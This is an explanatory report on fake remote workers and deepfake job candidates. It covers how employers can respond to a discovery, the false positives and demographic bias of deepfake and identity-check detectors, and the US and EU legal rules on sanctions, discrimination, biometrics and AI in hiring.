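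### Responding to a discovery

Tang advises cutting off access first and dismissing the person afterwards. LaSalle says companies often treat a fake employee instead as a poor performer who deserves time to improve. At financial and cryptocurrency companies, he has seen operatives use that time to take everything they could. Most operatives who lose access simply leave, because they don't want attention.

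A company that suspects an employee is fake can suspend his access for a day while it checks his identity. If he is genuine, it can restore his access and apologize, whereas a wrongful dismissal is much harder to undo. The suspension should cover every account and shared password, since a worker who has lost access to his email may still have a key to the company's code.

The company also needs to preserve evidence, so it should isolate the laptop, as KnowBe4 did, and avoid wiping it. Tang recommends using the access logs to work out what the person could reach and what he opened, and then writing an incident report. If the worker later threatens to publish stolen files, the logs may show whether he has them. After a case like Kim's, colleagues should also review the code he changed and check anyone he recommended for a job. The address a laptop is returned from can also help investigators.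 Joe's came back from an address that matched neither the one on his résumé nor the one Nisos had originally sent it to.

LaSalle says the other common mistake is not calling the FBI or the national police, who may already know about the group. KnowBe4 shared its data with the FBI and the security company Mandiant. Nisos worked with law enforcement to notify the man whose identity Joe had used. The employer should also get legal advice early, because it may have paid someone under sanctions.

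These steps go faster if the company has agreed on them beforehand. In HYPR's survey, nearly a quarter of cases took between one and three months to resolve. Keivan Bahmani of Mitek Systems recommends a written plan that tells all employees, not only those in HR and IT, how to report a suspicion. In almost every case Nisos has handled, according to Allens' interview with LaSalle, someone had already suspected the person was fake but didn't feel able to speak up or thought the evidence was too weak.

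## What screening costs honest candidates, and what the law requires

An employer that encourages staff to report suspicions will catch more fake employees, but it will also question more honest ones. Likewise, most of the candidates a deepfake detector flags are honest unless fake candidates are unusually common. An honest candidate may lose a job because of a flag and never learn of the flag. The employer faces legal risk either way, because paying a North Korean worker can breach sanctions and rejecting an honest candidate can amount to discrimination.

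### How an honest candidate gets flagged

Ordinary camera faults can make real video look fake. Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested 18 detectors on 10,000 videos, about 30% of them real, in *Reality Perception Gap*. Some of the real videos had common faults, such as a lens that kept refocusing or grain from low light. These faults added 20 to 39 percentage points to the share of real videos that three of the detectors wrongly flagged as fake. The test used general footage with social media compression, so the rates may differ in job interviews, but a cheap webcam in a dim bedroom has the same faults.

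Protecting honest people from false flags also made the detectors catch far fewer fakes. When Liu and colleagues allowed each detector to flag only 1% of real videos, none caught more than 15% of the fakes.

Voice detection has a similar problem because call programs often remove background noise as someone speaks. Zhu, Guimarães and colleagues (2025) warn in *AUDDT* that a sensitive detector may mistake the traces of this filtering for manipulation. *Cloned Voices, Real Consequences* (2026), a study of deepfake detection in Brazilian politics, reports an extreme case in which the detector labeled 98.9% of real recordings as fake after a speech-enhancement program called Resemble Enhance had processed them. That program probably changes a voice more than a normal noise filter does, but an honest candidate who uses such a filter could still be flagged.

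Voice detectors seem to be less affected by who is speaking. The detector in *Cloned Voices, Real Consequences* was more sensitive to audio processing than to speakers' demographics. *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) found no sign of bias by ethnicity or first language in another detector. The few errors that detector made involved poor recordings.

People who work in a second language may have more trouble with human suspicion. Baker McKenzie's summary of the eleven-government alert lists clumsy machine translation as a warning sign, but it could also come from an honest applicant who uses a translation program. In an interview, someone who pauses to translate a question can seem to be waiting for a chatbot. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Welling, Shaheen and colleagues, 2026), a legal alert from Holland & Knight, adds inconsistent name spellings to the list, but names from another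 alphabet often have more than one spelling.

The effects of a disability can also look like signs of a deepfake. A candidate who stammers may answer late, a blind candidate may not look at the camera, and facial paralysis can make lip movements look wrong. Some people can't hold up three fingers or wave a hand. Software that examines eye motions and lip-syncing, as Clarity says its product does, might wrongly flag some of these candidates. Nobody seems to have published how often detectors make this mistake with disabled people.

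A short online history can also count against a candidate. Morgan Lewis' *Managing Insider Threats and Fake Remote Worker Risks* (2026) lists sparse social media profiles and unverifiable references among its warning signs, but says each sign may be harmless on its own.

Requiring several warning signs, rather than just one, protects most honest candidates. Suppose an employer looks for eight signs, each appearing independently in 5% of honest candidates. About 34% of honest candidates would show at least one sign, 6% at least two and 0.6% at least three. In practice the signs often occur together. A recent immigrant may have a new phone number, a short online history, two spellings of their name and referees who are hard to reach. Requiring several signs would protect that person much less than the average candidate.

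### Which groups detectors flag more often

A 2021 study by Trinh and Liu tested three popular deepfake detectors and found sizeable differences in error rates between racial groups, according to *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026). The training data was overwhelmingly white faces, which can lead a detector to treat unfamiliar features of real faces as evidence of a fake.

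The problem persists in some widely used research models. *FairReL* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a standard detector labeled real Black women's faces as fake more than three times as often as real white men's.

*Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection* (Ezeakunne, Olabamipe and colleagues, 2026) compared ten earlier detectors with a new one on about 329,000 face images. It measured the gaps between groups in the share of fakes caught and in the share of real faces wrongly flagged. The table shows the larger gap, in percentage points.

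| Groups compared | Ten earlier detectors | New detector |
|---|---|---|
| Skin tone | 6.5 to 19.9 | 0.7 |
| Gender | 3.2 to 6.3 | 0.6 |
| Age | 6.8 to 47.5 | 1.1 |
| Gender and skin tone combined | 9.6 to 21.4 | 1.5 |

The age groups included children, so the gap among job seekers may be smaller. All the earlier detectors had an AUC of about 0.98 or 0.99, so a good average can hide large differences between groups. Ezeakunne and colleagues trained the new detector on a more even mix of groups and penalised it for wrongly flagging some groups more than others. It had the highest AUC and the smallest gaps, so fairness doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

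These studies tested research models on images of faces, and the commercial products that employers use in interviews may be better or worse. A buyer should ask the vendor for false positive rates by group, measured on live calls.

The evidence on identity checks is more encouraging, though products vary. Biometric Update's *GSA equity test shows selfie biometrics effective* describes a US government study that tested five products on nearly 4,000 volunteers. Two products worked equally well for all demographic groups, and two did badly for at least one group. The fifth rejected 53.1% of genuine users. In an earlier Department of Homeland Security test, the more effective face-matching systems performed consistently across demographic groups, according to Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance*.

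The *Identity Check Bias Evaluation Test Report* from New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs says the liveness check in the department's own service accepted every genuine user among 148 diverse volunteers. With so few people, the true rejection rate could be as high as about 2%, and higher within a single group.

Face-matching software can also wrongly match photographs of two different people. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* measures how often this happens, and the rate also varies by age, sex and race. This error helps an impostor pass, so it mainly harms the employer and the person whose identity the impostor stole.

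### When the same wrong flag repeats

A column in The Irish Times warns that if many employers use the same few systems, some candidates may be blocked repeatedly. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest people, and each candidate applies to ten employers. If the employers' errors are independent, nearly 10% of honest candidates get at least one flag, but almost nobody gets ten. Now suppose all ten employers use the same detector, and it always reacts to the same feature of someone's face or webcam. The total number of wrong flags is the same, but they all fall on 1% of honest candidates, who may then be rejected by all ten employers.

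*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of repeated rejection in another kind of hiring software. It studied 3.4 million people who applied to 156 employers through pymetrics, which scored applicants on online games. Among people who applied for ten positions, the software recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, which is more than chance would produce. The company reused game results for up to 330 days, so one bad result could affect a person's applications to several employers.

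Bommasani and colleagues also simulated what would happen if people applied more widely. Every applicant would have been recommended by at least one of the company's models. But applicants would have needed to submit 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) partly defends shared algorithms. If several firms rank candidates in the same order, the top candidates take the first jobs and the next ones move up, so rejection by one firm doesn't mean rejection by all. This defence doesn't apply to deepfake flags, because a candidate's deepfake score doesn't improve when someone else gets hired. An employer could reduce the harm by giving flagged candidates a different kind of check.

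### Sanctions and negligent hiring

American sanctions generally prohibit payments to North Korean workers. Welling and colleagues and Morgan Lewis both explain that civil liability is strict, which means the government doesn't have to prove that the employer knew who the worker was. This is settled law. Criminal charges, however, require a wilful violation.

An employer's precautions still matter, since the Treasury considers compliance programmes and voluntary disclosure when it sets a penalty. Neither law firm cites a case in which the government penalised an employer deceived by a fake worker. The risk of a fine may therefore be much smaller than the phrase "strict liability" suggests, at least for a company that takes precautions and reports what it finds.

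When a company discovers a fake employee, state law may require it to pay final wages by a deadline, while sanctions law may forbid the payment. Welling and colleagues suggest taking legal advice before paying and considering whether to block the money or hold it in escrow. If the company is wrong about the employee, it has withheld an honest person's wages, so it needs to establish the employee's identity quickly.

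Negligent hiring is a separate risk. Under this long-standing doctrine, an employer may have to compensate people harmed by an employee if it knew, or should have known, at the time of hiring that the employee was unfit. The National Law Review's *Your Next Data Breach May Start With a Job Interview* (2026) predicts that courts may decide employers should have checked for fake identities, given the FBI's public warnings. *Addressing the Threat of Fake Job Candidates* (Lundin, 2026) also calls fake hires a foreseeable risk.

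Neither article cites a case in which a court held an employer liable for hiring a deepfake candidate. Even if a court accepted that the risk was foreseeable, it would have to decide which precautions were reasonable. An employer could plausibly argue that a document check was enough, since a deepfake detector misses impostors who show their own faces.

### Discrimination and work authorisation in the United States

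Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bars employers from discriminating by race or national origin, among other characteristics. A company that ran a deepfake check only on applicants with Korean names or foreign accents would risk breaking it. The law also bars tests that apply to everyone but disproportionately exclude one group, unless the employer can justify the test as necessary for the job. How courts will apply this rule to deepfake detectors is still uncertain.

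Under American guidelines, a group's pass rate in a selection process can prompt scrutiny if it is less than four fifths of the most successful group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. The National Law Review recommends this test for facial recognition tools and says that documenting it gives an employer a defence.

The four-fifths test is a poor way to find unfair deepfake flags. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 3% of Black women and 1% of white men. Their pass rates are 97% and 99%, a ratio of 0.98, so the detector easily meets the test's 0.8 threshold even though it wrongly flags Black women three times as often. With the same threefold difference, it would fail only if it wrongly flagged more than about 27% of Black women and 9% of white men. Employers should compare false positive rates directly.

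They should also check pass rates for each job separately. Bommasani and colleagues found that the overall pass rates at pymetrics satisfied the four-fifths test, but about 11% of positions showed an adverse impact on Black applicants.

In the closest enforcement case, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that the facial recognition system in Rite Aid pharmacies "falsely flagged consumers, particularly women and people of color", according to The National Law Review. Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, and a disclaimer from the vendor did not protect the company. The settlement suggests that regulators expect companies to test such software themselves, though it doesn't set rules for hiring.

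The Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for applicants with disabilities, so a candidate who can't perform a hand movement should get another way to prove who they are. Before making an offer, an employer generally can't ask whether a disability explains someone's speech or gaze. But it can describe the check in advance and ask whether the candidate needs an adjustment, so that they don't have to explain a disability after being flagged.

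Work-authorisation law limits what an employer can do with identity documents. American employers must complete Form I-9 to verify that each new employee may work in the country. The Immigration and Nationality Act bars employers from making unfair demands for documents in this process or discriminating by citizenship status. Welling and colleagues warn employers not to respond to fraud by demanding extra documents, restricting jobs to citizens without a legal reason, or repeating the check when the law doesn't require it.

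They recommend asking for government photo ID during live interviews for all remote IT jobs. A company that does this should keep the check separate from Form I-9. It should also let candidates choose among several documents, because requiring an American passport would exclude everyone who isn't a citizen.

New York City has an additional law, Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools and notice to candidates. As Lundin explains, it covers tools that substantially assist or replace an employer's discretion. Software that automatically rejects flagged candidates seems much more likely to be covered than software that only prompts a second identity check.

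### Biometric data in Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of face geometry. Before collecting such data, a company must explain in writing why it wants the data and how long it will keep it, and get the person's written consent. It must also publish a policy for deleting the data, and it can't keep the data for more than three years after its last contact with the person.

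People can sue under BIPA without showing any harm beyond the violation itself. They can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. If an employer negligently matched 500 Illinois candidates' faces without their written consent, the claims could reach $500,000.

Matching a selfie to a driving licence normally involves scanning face geometry, so an employer should assume that BIPA applies. It is less clear whether BIPA covers a detector that only looks for signs of AI, because the detector may measure a face without identifying anyone. Getting written consent for both checks is much cheaper than going to court over whether the law covers the detector. A separate Illinois law requires notice and consent when an employer uses AI to analyse video interviews that applicants record and submit.

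Record-keeping rules can conflict with rules that require deletion. California requires employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, according to The National Law Review. A company that hires in both states may need to keep a record of its decision while deleting the face scan that led to it.

### Data protection in the EU

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an employer needs a legal basis to analyse a candidate's interview. It must also tell the candidate what it is doing and collect only the data it needs. Stricter rules apply to biometric data used to identify someone. As in Illinois, these rules clearly cover face matching, but it is more debatable whether they cover a detector that doesn't identify anyone.

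Consent is a weak legal basis in hiring. Under the GDPR, consent is valid only if people give it freely, and data protection authorities doubt that applicants can do so when they might lose the job by refusing. An equally good alternative, such as an in-person document check, makes the choice freer.

The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect someone. Where it allows such decisions for a contract or with explicit consent, the person can ask for human review, give their side and contest the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company, that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if another business relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a deepfake flag if recruiters reject nearly everyone who gets one.

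### The EU AI Act's new dates

The EU AI Act treats recruitment systems as high-risk. Its rules for them were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved that date to 2 December 2027, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Some guidance from early 2026 still gives the original date.

Once those rules apply, an employer will have to tell people that it uses a high-risk system, provide human oversight, watch for discrimination and keep logs, according to The National Law Review's *EU Nears Approval of Agreement to Delay Rules for AI Use* (2026). It will also have to follow the vendor's instructions.

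Whether a deepfake check counts as high-risk probably depends on how the employer uses it. The high-risk category includes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates. The Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports that the European Commission's draft guidance takes into account how much the system actually influences a decision. A system can be high-risk even if a person formally makes the final decision, so vendors that promise to leave decisions to people may still have to comply.

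A system already on the market before December 2027 falls under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. This could affect deepfake detectors, which vendors have to keep updating to catch new fakes. Routine retraining may not count as a significant change, but adding a new kind of analysis might.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned software that infers people's emotions in the workplace, with limited exceptions, and the European Commission's guidelines extend the ban to recruitment. A detector can check whether a candidate's lips match the sound without inferring emotions, but a product that treats nervousness as a sign of dishonesty could break the ban. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

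The 2026 amendment also lets employers and vendors use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias in AI systems generally, but only when strictly necessary, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Without such data, an employer would struggle to tell whether its detector flags some ethnic groups more than others.

### The case for more checks and the case against

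Security teams want many checks partly because fake candidates come back. Lundin says Ivan X, the deepfake candidate at Pindrop, applied for the same job again eight days after his first interview. He looked like a different person, and his deepfake improved after he left the second call and rejoined. Welling and colleagues warn that dismissed workers may also reapply under new names, using what they learned about the company. Employers therefore have a reason to keep evidence from earlier cases, such as delivery addresses and bank details.

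Close monitoring can also catch someone who has passed every earlier check. In 2025 Amazon noticed a slight delay in the keystrokes from a systems administrator's laptop, which suggested that someone was controlling it from abroad. The laptop was in Arizona, so an employer that checked only its location would probably have missed this.

But to find one such worker, a company has to collect data about everyone's typing. The Next Web reports that some security products record keystrokes and take screenshots, and quotes Bernard Montel of Tenable: "Too much monitoring can undermine trust". Job candidates have a further reason to object, because they may hand over a face scan and an identity document and still not get the job. If an employer keeps that data after rejecting them, a later breach could expose it to identity thieves.

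Recruiters also worry about driving good applicants away. There is little direct evidence on how candidates feel about deepfake checks. In a Gartner survey reported by The Irish Times, only 30% of people were comfortable with AI-led interviews, and 17% preferred them to interviews with a human. Candidates might object less to a short identity check by a person, especially if the employer explained why it was necessary.

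If companies return to in-person hiring, candidates with caring duties, disabilities or little money may find it harder to travel to interviews. The Irish Times column also describes a possible future in which people with connections get personal recruitment and everyone else has to prove themselves over a webcam.

Extensive checks are easiest to justify for jobs that give access to money, important code or large amounts of personal data. For a job with little access, limiting what a new employee can reach may protect the company better than collecting more data from every applicant.

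### Does the proposed compromise work?

Legal and security advisers broadly recommend giving every candidate for a role the same checks, relying on verifiable signals instead of nationality, and leaving decisions to people. Candidates also need a way to contest a flag.

Giving everyone the same checks prevents recruiters from singling out foreign applicants. But it can't correct a detector that makes more mistakes with some groups, and a disabled candidate may need a different check. An employer should therefore apply the same standard of proof to everyone but offer more than one way to meet it.

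Adam Finkelstein of Alvarez & Marsal told the Financial Times that nationality, remote-work patterns or an unusual career should not make someone a suspect, according to The Next Web. He prefers signals such as "impossible travel", when one account logs in from two places too far apart for the time between logins. These give an employer something specific to investigate, but verifiable data can still work against a particular group. For example, migrants are more likely to log in from abroad or have foreign references. The pymetrics games had no open questions about race, yet the results still disadvantaged Black applicants in some jobs. The best signals are ones an honest person can easily clear up, such as an address that doesn't match a document.

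Human review is the weakest part of the compromise if the reviewer only watches the video again. Liu and colleagues asked 212 students and 13 AI specialists to judge 22 clips. Participants called about a third of the real clips fake, and the specialists did no better than the students. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, self-rated IT experts did slightly better than others, with a median accuracy of 72% compared with about 67%.

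A reviewer can also preserve the software's bias without adding any. If the software wrongly flags people in one group three times as often as people in another, and the reviewer dismisses half of those false flags in each group, people in the first group are still wrongly flagged three times as often. Reviewers therefore need evidence from outside the video and the authority to overrule the software.

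Candidates can contest a flag only if they know about it. Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer must give applicants a copy of a background report before rejecting them because of it, which gives them a chance to dispute mistakes. It is unsettled whether a vendor's deepfake flag counts as such a report, but an employer could follow the same procedure voluntarily.

An employer can tell a flagged candidate that it couldn't confirm their identity and offer another way to confirm it, without revealing which detail triggered the flag. Security teams may object that an explanation would teach fraudsters what to fix, but withholding that detail avoids most of the risk. Someone who wasn't involved in the original decision should review the new evidence while the job is still open. If the candidate passes, the employer should remove the flag from its records and correct any copy it has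 shared with a hiring platform.

Resolving false positives needn't be expensive. A company that interviews 1,000 honest candidates a year, using a detector with a 1% false positive rate, would have about ten cases to resolve. If the number is much larger, the company should reconsider the detector.
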